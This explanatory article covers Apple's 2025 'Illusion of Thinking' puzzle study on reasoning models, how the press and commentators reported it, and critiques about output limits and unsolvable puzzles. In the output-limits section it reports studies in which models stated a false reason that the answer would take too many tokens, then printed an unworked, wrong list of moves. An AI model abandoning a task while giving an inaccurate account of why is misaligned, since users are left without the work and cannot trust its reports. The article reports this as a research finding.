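# The public reception of Apple's 2025 "Illusion of Thinking" study and its claims about machine reasoning

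## The Apple study and what it claimed

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, reported that leading AI "reasoning" models solved small logic puzzles well but almost never solved large ones. The six researchers worked at Apple, Parshin Shojaee as an intern. As they made each puzzle bigger, the models' accuracy slipped and then dropped to zero or close to it, a pattern the team called accuracy collapse. Newspapers and long-standing critics of the technology read the result as evidence that AI cannot really reason. Many people who build or use these systems replied that the test was broken. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* still used the study as an example of a credible critique.

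### The models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM answers a prompt one token at a time, where a token is roughly a short word or part of one. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output.

A reasoning model is an LLM further trained to write out its working at length before answering. The Apple team calls these models "large reasoning models", or LRMs. Researchers call the working a chain of thought, which Quanta Magazine describes as "streams of synthetic text that the models emit before arriving at an answer". Its tokens are called thinking tokens. The text resembles a student's scratch paper, with trial solutions, corrections, and sometimes the same check repeated many times.

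Every model also has an output limit, the largest number of tokens it can produce in one response, including both its working and its answer. For the main models in the study, the limit was 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

The team wanted to see what written-out reasoning adds to a model's performance, so it chose models available with and without it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with thinking on or off, while DeepSeek offers R1, a reasoning model, and V3, its standard counterpart. Both companies let users read the reasoning. The researchers added OpenAI's o3-mini for the experiments in which only the final answer mattered. All of these models were released in the winter of 2024–25.

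### Four puzzles with a dial

Developers mostly demonstrate reasoning models on competition mathematics and programming problems. Shojaee and colleagues distrust those tests because the questions may be in the models' training data, a problem called contamination, and because scoring usually checks only the final answer, not how the model reached it. A puzzle with simple rules lets researchers check every step and increase the difficulty gradually by raising the puzzle size, N, while the logic stays the same. Puzzles do not fully solve the contamination problem, though. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, and the team concedes in the revised paper that the standard solutions are probably in the training data.

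The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the left peg with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to rebuild the same tower on the right peg. Only one disk may move at a time, only from the top of a stack, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. With three disks, numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 3, the shortest solution takes seven moves:

1. Disk 1 goes to the right peg.
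2. Disk 2 goes to the middle peg.
3. Disk 1 goes to the middle peg, on top of disk 2.
4. Disk 3 goes to the right peg, which is now empty.
5. Disk 1 goes to the left peg.
6. Disk 2 goes to the right peg, on top of disk 3.
7. Disk 1 goes to the right peg, and the tower is complete.

In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, the solver takes three moves to shift the top two disks aside, moves the largest disk on the fourth, and takes three more to put the other two back on top of it. The same method works for any number of disks. With N disks, the solver moves the top N − 1 aside, moves the largest, and then moves the N − 1 back on top. If T(N) is the fewest moves for N disks, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, and since T(1) = 1, T(N) = 2^N − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, although the instructions for generating them stay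 a few lines long.

Checker Jumping is played on a single row, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty space between them. The two colours have to swap sides. A checker may slide forward into the empty space or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, but cannot move backward. The shortest solution has (N + 1)² − 1 moves.

River Crossing resembles the missionaries-and-cannibals problem. N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, or three in the larger versions, and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. In Blocks World, N lettered blocks start in two stacks, and the solver must combine them into one stack that alternates blocks from the original two, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

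### How the test ran

Each prompt contained the rules, a small solved example and a request for the complete list of moves. For the Tower of Hanoi, the example was the seven-move solution above. The team ran each model 25 times at each size of each puzzle. Repetition matters because an LLM normally picks its tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

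A program then extracted the moves from the response and ran them on a simulator that enforced the rules and recorded the first illegal move. An answer passed only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, with no partial credit. It did not have to be the shortest solution. The models had no tools, so they had to write out every move themselves instead of writing and running a short program.

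With only 25 runs, a model that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 11 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence bound. But past the collapse point, the models keep failing as the puzzles get larger, so the overall shape of the curves does not depend on any single batch.

### What the team found

The researchers compared each reasoning model with its standard counterpart at equal inference-time compute, meaning the computation a model uses while it answers. They describe three regimes. The standard models did better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds collapsed on large ones. The paper's title makes it easy to forget that the reasoning models' longer working helped on the medium-sized puzzles.

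The breaking points differed a good deal from puzzle to puzzle:

| Puzzle | What N counts | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | grows about in line with N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
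| Blocks World | blocks | grows about in line with N | 30 blocks |

These sizes are approximate because they vary by model. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, still solved 18 percent of the eight-disk Hanoi puzzles and collapsed only at nine disks. Accuracy also sometimes fell before the collapse, and the same model was already down to 44 percent on Blocks World with four blocks.

Solution length alone does not explain the failures, because they began at different lengths in different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11. Its first wrong move often came around move 100 in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but at about move 4 in three-pair River Crossing.

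The team's explanation is that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models had little chance to learn the pattern. This is a guess that the experiments did not test, and outsiders cannot check it because they cannot search the companies' training text. Another explanation may be that River Crossing requires the solver to search for a solution, while Hanoi can be solved by a set procedure. The researchers answer that at these sizes the River Crossing search is tiny compared with the search for a 255-move Hanoi solution. This seems only partly convincing, since a solver who knows the Hanoi procedure does not need to search.

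Apple's researchers also used the simulator to check the intermediate solutions in Claude's reasoning. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On harder puzzles, it found the correct solution late, after wrong attempts. Beyond the point where accuracy collapsed, its reasoning contained no correct solutions.

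Two examples in the revised paper show that some of the problems start well below the puzzle sizes at which accuracy collapses. In a Hanoi puzzle with two disks, which takes three moves, Claude's written reasoning reaches the answer almost at once, then repeats it six times, partly because of a supposed typo in the question. In a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs, the reasoning wrongly labels several legal moves as violations, then misses a real one and ends with an illegal solution marked as correct.

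Much of the later argument concerns two further results. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models began to use fewer thinking tokens on harder puzzles, even though they were well below their output limit. When the researchers included the solution algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

### What they measured and what they concluded

The study's measurement is fairly narrow. It covers how often a handful of models, working without tools, wrote out a complete and flawless list of moves for four kinds of puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues stay close to this measurement when they say in their abstract that the models have "limitations in exact computation".

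In the conclusion, the team goes further and writes that the models fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain thresholds of complexity. This follows from the data only if writing out puzzle moves can represent reasoning in general. The team sometimes makes this assumption without stating it, as when they take near-zero accuracy on the larger Hanoi puzzles to indicate "complete reasoning failure" in a figure caption.

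The strongest claim in "The Illusion of Thinking" is that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Though hedged, this claim extends from particular models to the whole way of building them, so it is partly about models that did not yet exist. The experiments can show the limits of the one generation they cover, but they include no trend over time that would distinguish a fundamental barrier from a limit the next models would pass.

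In its limitations section, "The Illusion of Thinking" calls its puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" that may not represent messier problems or ones that depend on knowledge. It adds that most experiments relied on access through the companies' interfaces, which revealed little about how the models work internally. It also notes that few real tasks come with a simulator that can check each step.

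*The Illusion of Thinking* never states flatly that the models cannot reason. The abstract on Apple's research page ends by raising "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", and later versions drop "crucial" and "true". But the researchers chose the title, and anyone who reads only that will come away with a stronger claim than the text makes.

### Publication and revision

"The Illusion of Thinking" has changed since people argued about it in June 2025. By November the team had revised it and added an appendix answering its critics. The appendix addresses whether the models hit their output limits, whether random token sampling explains the collapse, whether the larger River Crossing puzzles were suitable, whether the algorithm result was specific to Hanoi, and why the models had no tools. The researchers also cut the largest Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles and ran some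 new experiments, so figures quoted in June may not appear in the current text.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the study for its December 2025 meeting in San Diego. Apple (2025) announced the presentation on 21 November, and 9to5Mac (2025), a news site that covers the company, noted in its report that industry researchers had criticized the paper. Apple's schedule, *Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) 2025* (2025), lists a poster session for it on 3 December, and the conference's own site also lists *The Illusion of Thinking*. The poster did not have the "spotlight" label that several other Apple papers carried that week.

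The paper's acceptance means that reviewers found it good enough to present, but readers can still disagree with its conclusion about fundamental barriers. Calling it an "unreviewed preprint" was fair in June but out of date by the end of the year.

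## How the press and social media reported the study

In June 2025 people cited the Apple study in support of four different claims. From the most modest to the most sweeping, they were:

1. The failure claim: these models failed these puzzles above a certain size.
2. The barrier claim: current models face a fundamental barrier.
3. The no-reasoning claim: the models do not reason at all.
4. The AGI claim: LLMs will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

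Coverage of the study defined AGI in different ways. *AI reasoning models aren't as smart as they were cracked up*, a Live Science news report, described AGI as systems that outperform humans at most tasks. In his essay on the study, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, called for a system that combines human adaptability with a computer's reliability. Only Marcus's definition rules out a system that makes mistakes in long arithmetic.

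Each claim in the list goes further beyond the puzzle results than the one below it. Concluding from the failures that there is a barrier requires assuming that later models built the same way will fail the same way. Saying that the models do not reason at all requires discounting the medium-sized puzzles, on which the written-out working helped. The AGI claim depends on what AGI requires and on whether developers can compensate for an LLM's weaknesses with other software, neither of which Apple's team studied.

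A person can believe the AGI claim for reasons unrelated to Apple's puzzles. In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, the blogger Sean Goedecke (2025) wrote that he does not think language models are on the path to superintelligence, but that he still did not like Apple's paper very much.

"The Illusion of Thinking" stated without qualification that reasoning models failed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity, but said only that current approaches "may" face fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning. Much of the coverage made stronger claims.

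### The news reports

The most accurate headline was probably *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age. It claims only that the models failed. The article's opening sentence goes further and describes a barrier, "fundamental limitations", but fairly attributes that concern to the researchers.

Other outlets paired a careful headline with a much bolder line underneath. Jon Keegan covered the study for Sherwood News as Apple was opening its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), its yearly event for new software. His headline, *With WWDC on deck, Apple says “reasoning” AI models collapse with complexity*, matched the study's claim that the models fail, but the line below it said Apple had found them "merely pattern matching" and not reasoning. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before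 WWDC* (2025) also gave the main takeaway as sophisticated pattern matching in place of genuine reasoning. The abstract of *The Illusion of Thinking* does not mention pattern matching, and it ends by raising questions about the models' reasoning without answering them.

John Gruber, who writes the Apple-focused blog Daring Fireball, put the claim that reasoning models don't reason in his 2025 headline: "Apple Researchers Publish Paper on the Limits of Reasoning Models ...". He quoted the paper's abstract below it, so readers could compare the two.

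RCR Wireless, a telecoms trade site, made the strongest claim in the headline of *Work-shy AI collapses under questioning*, which ended with "Apple debunks AGI myth". Much of the article concerns the finding that the models used fewer thinking tokens on the hardest puzzles, which the writer described as trying less and then giving up. That is a reasonable popular account of an odd result, but a drop in token counts on four puzzles does not come close to refuting AGI under any definition.

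Three longer reports better show what someone who hadn't read the paper would have learned about it. Victor Tangermann wrote *Apple Researchers Just Released a Damning Paper That Pours Cold Water* for the technology site Futurism. ITPro published *‘A complete accuracy collapse’* for people who buy and run business technology, and the business newsletter Tech Brew published *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models*.

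| Report | Headline's verdict | Highest claim in the text | Named a puzzle | Cited a critic | Said the paper was an unreviewed preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangermann | "Damning" | Barrier, quoted from the paper | No | No | No |
| ITPro | "Huge blow" to developers | Barrier, partly hedged | Yes, Tower of Hanoi | No | No |
| Tech Brew | An "industry stir" | Barrier, quoted from the paper | No | Yes | No |

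The articles make somewhat weaker claims than their headlines might suggest. None of the three asserts in its own voice that the models do not reason at all, although Tangermann comes close when he writes that the Apple team describes the industry's claimed reasoning as merely an illusion.

Of the three outlets, only ITPro explained the puzzles the models had to solve. Without that explanation, readers told that "accuracy collapsed" on "complex problems" may well picture a failure at medicine or law. To judge how much the result matters, they need to know that the models failed to write out 255 disk moves without an error.

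Some reports also contained mistakes, a few of which changed the meaning. According to the abstract, the models' reasoning *effort*, meaning the thinking tokens they use, rises with complexity and then falls. Tangermann wrote that their reasoning *abilities* decline, and Information Age likewise reported that reasoning ability rose up to a point and then dropped off. Ability did fall on the larger puzzles, but that is a separate result, and nothing in the study suggests that the models got better at reasoning as the puzzles grew. Tangermann also took "adequate token budget" to mean sufficient training, when it refers to the number of tokens a model has available for its answer. He then attributed the collapse to overthinking, a word Apple's team had used about the easy puzzles.

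ITPro reported that the models were "graded highly for each step" on the three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but the grading was all or nothing. The article also speculated about a fatal flaw that makes models lose focus when they work on a problem for too long. That is hard to reconcile with its own report that the models stopped using tokens early.

Some coverage misreported which models Apple tested. Tangermann's list included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini, and Tech Brew added OpenAI's o1, but Apple tested none of these. ITPro was more careful, saying that the paper "names" o1, o3 and Gemini, but its headline still described the result as a huge blow to Google, even though Apple had tested no Google models.

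Tech Brew had an advantage over the other two because it published after the first rebuttals had appeared. It cited Ethan Mollick, an associate professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, who had said on LinkedIn that the conclusions were "being vastly overstated" and compared the excitement to earlier predictions of an AI collapse that had not come true. The newsletter also pointed readers to Marcus for the other side. This is ordinary newspaper balance, and it left readers much better placed than coverage that included the word "damning" without an opposing view.

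9to5Mac corrected its tone in a later article. Its first article treated it as accepted that ordinary LLMs "have no ability to reason" and reported that the newer models' reasoning failed on fairly simple logic puzzles. Whether ordinary LLMs can reason was never settled, and Apple's experiments could not have settled it. In the later article, *Apple’s LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models*, the writer began by saying that the reactions made it look as if the paper had toppled the whole LLM industry, which was far from true. The writer still thought the paper might be the best attempt yet to bring a long-running argument among machine-learning researchers to the general public.

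### Posts, an essay and its afterlives

Social media users described the study in simpler and broader terms. Josh Wolfe, a venture capitalist at Lux Capital, posted on X that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" LLM reasoning. He was referring to Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of neural networks who has argued since 1998 that they do well on problems like those in their training data and break down outside that range.

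Marcus opened his essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* with Wolfe's post and called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs." He went further, writing that the chance of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI was truly remote, and that anyone who sees LLMs as a direct route to the kind of AGI that would transform society for the good was kidding themselves.

Marcus's article is more qualified than its title. He conceded that many people also fail at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, and called this a weakness in the paper's argument. He expected LLMs to stay useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least the next decade, and he denied that the study meant the end of neural networks. He also quoted Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University computer scientist and fellow sceptic, who said that the failure to learn an algorithm reliably was "not a complete deal killer" for using these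 models.

The essay also quotes a private message to Marcus from Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead researchers. Mirzadeh wrote that the team was not arguing that the models lack intelligence because they, unlike humans, have limits. But he added that, judging from the models' written thoughts, "their process is not logical and intelligent". This is close to the claim that the models do not reason. Reporters who read the paper as making that claim went beyond its text, though perhaps not beyond what Mirzadeh believed.

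Marcus reported the readership figures himself. In a follow-up, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he put the audience for the first essay at well over 150,000, the largest in his newsletter's history. Some days later, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he gave a figure of about 90,000 for the follow-up. These numbers are plausible for such a public argument, but outsiders cannot check them, and they may include people who did not finish reading.

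The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, then reposted the essay on its magazine's blog, and a French version followed. The Guardian ran an adaptation with a headline that began "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do" and went on to call for rethinking the hype. Marcus said his editor there told him that readers were spending noticeably longer on it than usual.

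That headline conflates easy and hard versions of the Tower of Hanoi. In the original essay, Marcus says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the puzzle with practice, and he advises beginners to start with a few disks. The models could also solve it with a few disks, but they broke down at around eight, where Marcus says many people go wrong.

Marcus's wording seems to have reached The Guardian's news coverage as well. The YouTube channel AI Explained, in a video titled *Apple’s ‘AI Can’t Reason’ Claim Seen By 13M+*, mentions that the newspaper quoted a description of the paper as "pretty devastating", a phrase from his essay. The same verdict appeared that week in a newsletter, on a learned society's website and in a national newspaper. It came largely from Marcus, who had held the view for a quarter of a century, though a reader could reasonably have thought that several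 experts had reached it.

The video takes its name from a post on X that began with the word "breaking" and whose message, as the presenter relays it, was that AI models do not reason at all and only memorise patterns. The post had more than 13 million views according to the video's title, and tens of millions according to the presenter. Either number would be far larger than Marcus's readership, although a view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

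The study offers less support for the post's claim about memorising than for its claim about reasoning. The closest the study comes to the memorising claim is the team's untested guess about River Crossing.

Marcus reported that *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* was more popular than *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* on his own site, but the order was reversed on Hacker News, a forum where mostly technical readers vote links up. There, tu7001's thread on the first article had 81 points and spwestwood's thread on the second had 343. Points measure interest rather than agreement. Near the top of the smaller thread, a commenter wrote, "In other news, water is wet." A reader in the larger thread was glad to see articles of this kind.

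Some people tried the puzzle themselves. In the comments under the ACM's copy of the essay, one reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had returned a correct eight-disk solution along with code. Another reported getting nine disks to work, with an animation, but only at off-peak times. These reports are weak evidence against Apple's result because one or two successes don't show how often a model succeeds, and the study didn't allow code.

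### The dissenters

The commentators who pushed back in June did not all reject the same claims, and some of them agreed with the strongest ones.

M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, asked in *Reasoning About the Reasoning of Reasoning Models* whether Apple had just nuked the AI industry and answered, "Lol, no." He agreed that the models do not reason as people do and that LLMs are not the direct path to AGI, but complained that hardly anyone had said otherwise. In his view, the paper refuted a straw man based on a marketing term. He was most interested in the models' collapse on puzzles past a certain size, which he saw as an obvious problem for scaling that the companies presumably knew about.

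He is right that "reasoning model" is partly a sales label, but some people may have taken it literally. ITPro quoted OpenAI's announcement of its first such model, o1-preview, which said the model spends more time thinking before it responds, "much like a person would". Since OpenAI advertised the model this way, it is reasonable to test the claim.

Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog many developers read, objected to the amount of attention the study received. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a short post that links to Marcus's piece of the same name, Willison (2025) called the study a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose failings in LLMs. He acknowledged that he had skimmed the paper and had not thought it worth digging into. His post is therefore better evidence of how working programmers received the story than of flaws in the experiments.

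Willison and Marcus disagree less than their tone suggests. Willison wrote that he does not care whether LLMs lead to AGI, only whether they are useful today to someone who understands their limitations. Marcus answered that the tools having some use does not stop him from addressing "rampant but misguided claims of imminent AGI". Both can be right, because Willison was talking about what the tools can do now and Marcus about what their makers promise.

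The presenter of *Apple's 'AI Can't Reason' Claim Seen By 13M+* had read the paper in full and argued mainly that it contained nothing new. He said that because an LLM works by probabilities, even a tiny chance of error at each step will lead to a mistake over enough steps. He showed the same pattern in multiplication, where models without tools stop getting correct answers once the numbers have enough digits. Newer models only raise the number of digits at which this happens. He doubted that any serious AI researcher would have been surprised by the results, though one person can't vouch for that. He also made mistakes, such as giving Claude's output limit as 128,000 tokens when the study allowed 64,000. Apparently in good faith, he repeated a rebuttal co-credited to Claude that later turned out to have started as a joke.

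The presenter suspected that the researchers had made up their minds beforehand. He said they had planned to compare models on mathematics benchmarks, found that the reasoning models did better there, and switched to puzzles. The paper gives a different reason for the switch, the risk of contamination. The published record cannot establish the researchers' motive, but the paper does report that reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that the team wanted to hide those models' successes.

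It was fair for the press to report that these systems fail on long, exact procedures, even if specialists had known this for years and some complained that it was old news. The claim was true, and most readers had not heard it before.

### Why it travelled

Several explanations circulated at the time, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The paper's wording clearly helped it get attention. Willison thought the title had attracted people who already regard LLMs as "over-hyped junk". Tangermann, ITPro, Tech Brew and Live Science all quoted the same sentence from the abstract, which includes the phrase "complete accuracy collapse". The phrase is vivid and, for these puzzles, correct, but it does not describe what the models were doing when their accuracy collapsed, so writers can use it to support almost any conclusion.

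Apple's name shaped coverage of the study in a way that a university's could not have. Live Science described the study as a major blow against the company's competitors. Headlines attributed the paper's claims to "Apple", although six researchers wrote it and nobody had presented it as the company's position on AI.

By Marcus's account, Kambhampati was perhaps the first to show that a reasoning model, o1, had the kind of problem that Apple documented. Marcus was delighted in June that people were "finally starting to pay attention", which implies that they had not paid much before. Apple's study may have drawn more attention because a famous company was behind it, but a catchier title, a larger set of models or a later date could also explain the difference. Comparing one pair of papers is not enough to separate these explanations.

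Commentators favored timing as the explanation for the attention the study received. Live Science dates its appearance on Apple's research site to 7 June, days before WWDC. Reporters were already writing about Apple that week and expected little from it on AI, so the study gave them something to write about. MacRumors and Keegan both mentioned the conference in their headlines.

The idea that Apple chose the date on purpose is conjecture. Siegler found the timing "fairly convenient" for a company about to be harshly criticized over its own AI, but said he was not questioning the research. Tangermann asked whether Apple was hedging its bets, and attributed the thought to unnamed others. A reader commenting under Marcus's follow-up had also seen the theory and called it almost a conspiracy theory. None of them offered evidence beyond the dates. Many of the same researchers had published a critical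 paper on LLMs the year before, so the work did not start as a way to distract from a thin keynote. An executive could still have picked the week, but that would not change the study's results.

A final explanation for the story's spread is what the AI companies themselves were saying. *Apple's 'AI Can't Reason' Claim Seen By 13M+* places the viral post next to a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the day before the video, that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive was also in the headlines for warning of mass losses of office jobs. In the presenter's reading, people who had been hearing for weeks that machines were about to take over were eager for a paper that seemed to show otherwise. This reading can't be tested, but unlike the other explanations, it accounts for why so many people with no interest in Apple or logic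 puzzles shared the story.

### A year later

The simple version of the story continued to circulate after the paper was revised. Around mid-2026, the newsletter Ninzaverse again told readers about the time Apple "managed to break" the world's best reasoning models. It said Apple had concluded that the models were mostly matching patterns, not truly reasoning. The writer had covered the paper a year earlier in an issue that went "a little viral".

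In July 2025, Quanta Magazine called the critique credible, which is a much weaker claim than saying it settled the question.

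## Whether the accuracy collapse was real or an artefact of the test

In Apple's study, accuracy, measured as the share of flawless answers, collapsed as the puzzles got larger. Hardly anyone disputes this result, but critics argued that it was an artefact, caused by the way the team set up the test rather than by a lack of the ability the team wanted to measure.

Apple's simulator gave the same score of zero to different kinds of failure. A model may be unable to find or carry out the solution even with a full attempt and plenty of room to answer, which is what people usually mean by "cannot". It may stop early or shorten an answer it could have continued. Or the format may make success impossible, because the answer is too long to print or the puzzle has no solution.

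The team's filtering may have blurred the difference further. The researchers analysed only responses that included a list of moves in the requested format. A response that plainly declined the task would presumably have been excluded, while one that gave up and invented a list would have been counted as wrong. It is unclear from the published numbers how much this mattered. The number of scored responses evidently varied, since DeepSeek-R1's 18.2 percent on eight disks cannot come from exactly 25 responses, each worth four percentage points.

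### Output limits

The June version of the study included Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and from 13 disks up the models had no room to print the answer. Alex Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, set out the arithmetic. The paper began as a joke, but anyone can check its sums. Using OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, Lawsen put one move at about 10 tokens. A complete list for N disks then takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens:

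| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for one complete list | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The limit therefore guarantees failure from 13 disks up. Twelve disks is borderline. Apple's prompt required the model to include the complete list of moves whenever it explored a solution in its working, and a model that wrote the 12-disk list both there and in its answer would need about 82,000 tokens. Accuracy collapsed at eight disks, where a model could write out the complete list 25 times before reaching the limit.

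An earlier version of Lawsen's paper reached a conclusion much worse for Apple. It assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves so far after every move, so that M moves cost 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens. Eight disks would then need about 326,000 tokens, and models would hit the token limit between six and seven disks, close enough to where accuracy collapsed to suggest that the limit was the cause. Readers pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles. Lawsen corrected the paper and now writes that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits".

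Apple's researchers responded in the revised *Illusion of Thinking* by dropping the puzzles with more than 12 disks and examining where the remaining answers went wrong. The first wrong move comes long before the end of the list. In the eight-disk puzzle, it comes around move 40 of 255 according to their reply to critics, or around move 50 according to a later part of the same appendix. Marcus called the output-limit objection a "partial truth" that the team should have addressed, but he too pointed out, correctly as far as the hard limit goes, that it cannot explain failure at eight disks.

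But a model can stop because of the token limit long before reaching it. One researcher reran the Hanoi test that June with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From nine disks up, its responses stated that the full list would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list in the requested format without working it out. The nine-disk list takes about 5,100 tokens, or 8 percent of the limit, so the stated reason was wrong. Lawsen quotes a similar output, which someone else had posted on X, that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

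These answers show that the models did not work through the puzzle, but not that they were unable to. They also weaken the paper's argument from early errors, because a list of moves printed without any working will usually go wrong early too. An error at move 40 rules out the hard limit on output length as the cause, but the model may still have given up.

A handful of transcripts can't show how common this was. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) counted the cases. They gave six reasoning models 270 Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks. A panel of LLMs then searched the written reasoning for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. The researchers separated failures in which the model made such a statement and gave up from those in which it made a real attempt but got the answer wrong.

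Giving up accounted for 73.4 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66.3 percent of DeepSeek-R1's. Apple's study happened to focus on these two reasoning models, which gave up unusually often. For the other four models, most failures were real attempts, and giving up accounted for only 5.1 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

The MIT team calls the behaviour "context anxiety", though it measured sentences in the output rather than a feeling. The team thinks the models misjudge length. When a response contained such sentences, the model's own estimate of the tokens it had used was about 24 percent too high. That error seems too small to explain the behaviour, since a model that overestimated the nine-disk list by 24 percent would still expect to use only about a tenth of its limit.

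A training experiment in the same paper suggests that the models often would have failed even if they had kept going. Igbinedion and colleagues took GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, and trained it further on correct solutions whose reasoning never mentioned running out of room. They then tested it on disk counts not included in that training. At seven disks, the measured rate of such mentions fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 percent, or one more puzzle out of 30. Where the model stopped giving up, it mostly made long attempts that failed. It is weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result doesn't settle what Claude could have done, but it is a reason not to assume that a model could have solved every puzzle it abandoned.

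Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection another way, by not asking for long answers. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt the Tower of Hanoi in short stages, with each prompt asking for the next few moves from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

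With only ten trials at each size, a model that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. Working in stages also adds difficulty, because a solver who picks up the puzzle halfway has to work out which part of the procedure comes next. Still, the result makes it hard to blame the failures on the length of the answer alone.

If models gave up on working through the list, that would explain why they used fewer thinking tokens near the collapse. This explanation fits Claude, whose reasoning people have read. But Apple's team found that the fall was most pronounced in o3-mini and less severe in Claude, and the explanation is harder to check in o3-mini because the researchers could not read its reasoning.

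### Impossible puzzles

The June version also included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which have no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take the general rule from earlier mathematical work. At most three pairs can cross with a boat that holds two people, and at most five with a boat that holds three. Any number of pairs can cross if the boat holds four or more.

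The reason is easier to see than the formula suggests. Since actors need their own agent beside them when a rival's is present, each bank must hold complete pairs whenever there are agents on both. With a boat for three, the argument then runs as follows:

1. All the agents start on the left. The first trip that puts some of them on the right while others stay behind can bring at most three, so the right bank then holds at most three pairs.
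2. Someone has to row back. The only way to keep complete pairs on both banks is to send back one pair, which leaves two. (All the agents on the right could go back instead, but that undoes the progress.)
3. A boat for three can then take one pair over, and one pair must bring it back. The right bank never holds more than two pairs while the boat is on the left.
4. The only way out of this shuttle is for all the remaining agents to cross in one trip, and at most three fit. Two pairs plus three pairs makes five.

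With four places, two pairs can cross and one can return, so every round trip gains a pair.

A score of zero on a puzzle with no solution gives no information about a model's reasoning. Lawsen went further and wrote that the models received zeros "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but he quotes no response in which a model recognized that a puzzle was unsolvable.

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues restrict River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They explain that from six pairs up, the larger boat changes the puzzle's structure and makes it "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". This wording understates the problem, because the excluded puzzles are impossible to solve. Their main reply, that accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, is better. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so the collapse remains after the impossible cases are removed.

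The failure at three pairs seems to depend on the wording. The researcher who reran the Hanoi test also found that models did much better on this puzzle when it used the familiar names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", than when it used "actors" and "agents". Solutions for three pairs are also easy to find online, including on Wikipedia, which counts against the Apple team's guess that the models had rarely encountered them. Perhaps the models had learned the solution along with the familiar names and could not work it out without them. That would still be a weakness, but a narrower one than being unable to plan 11 moves.

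Not every reasoning model of that generation showed the same collapse. With prompts close to Apple's, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable river-crossing puzzles that use a two-person boat. It struggled most with the puzzles that have four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work.

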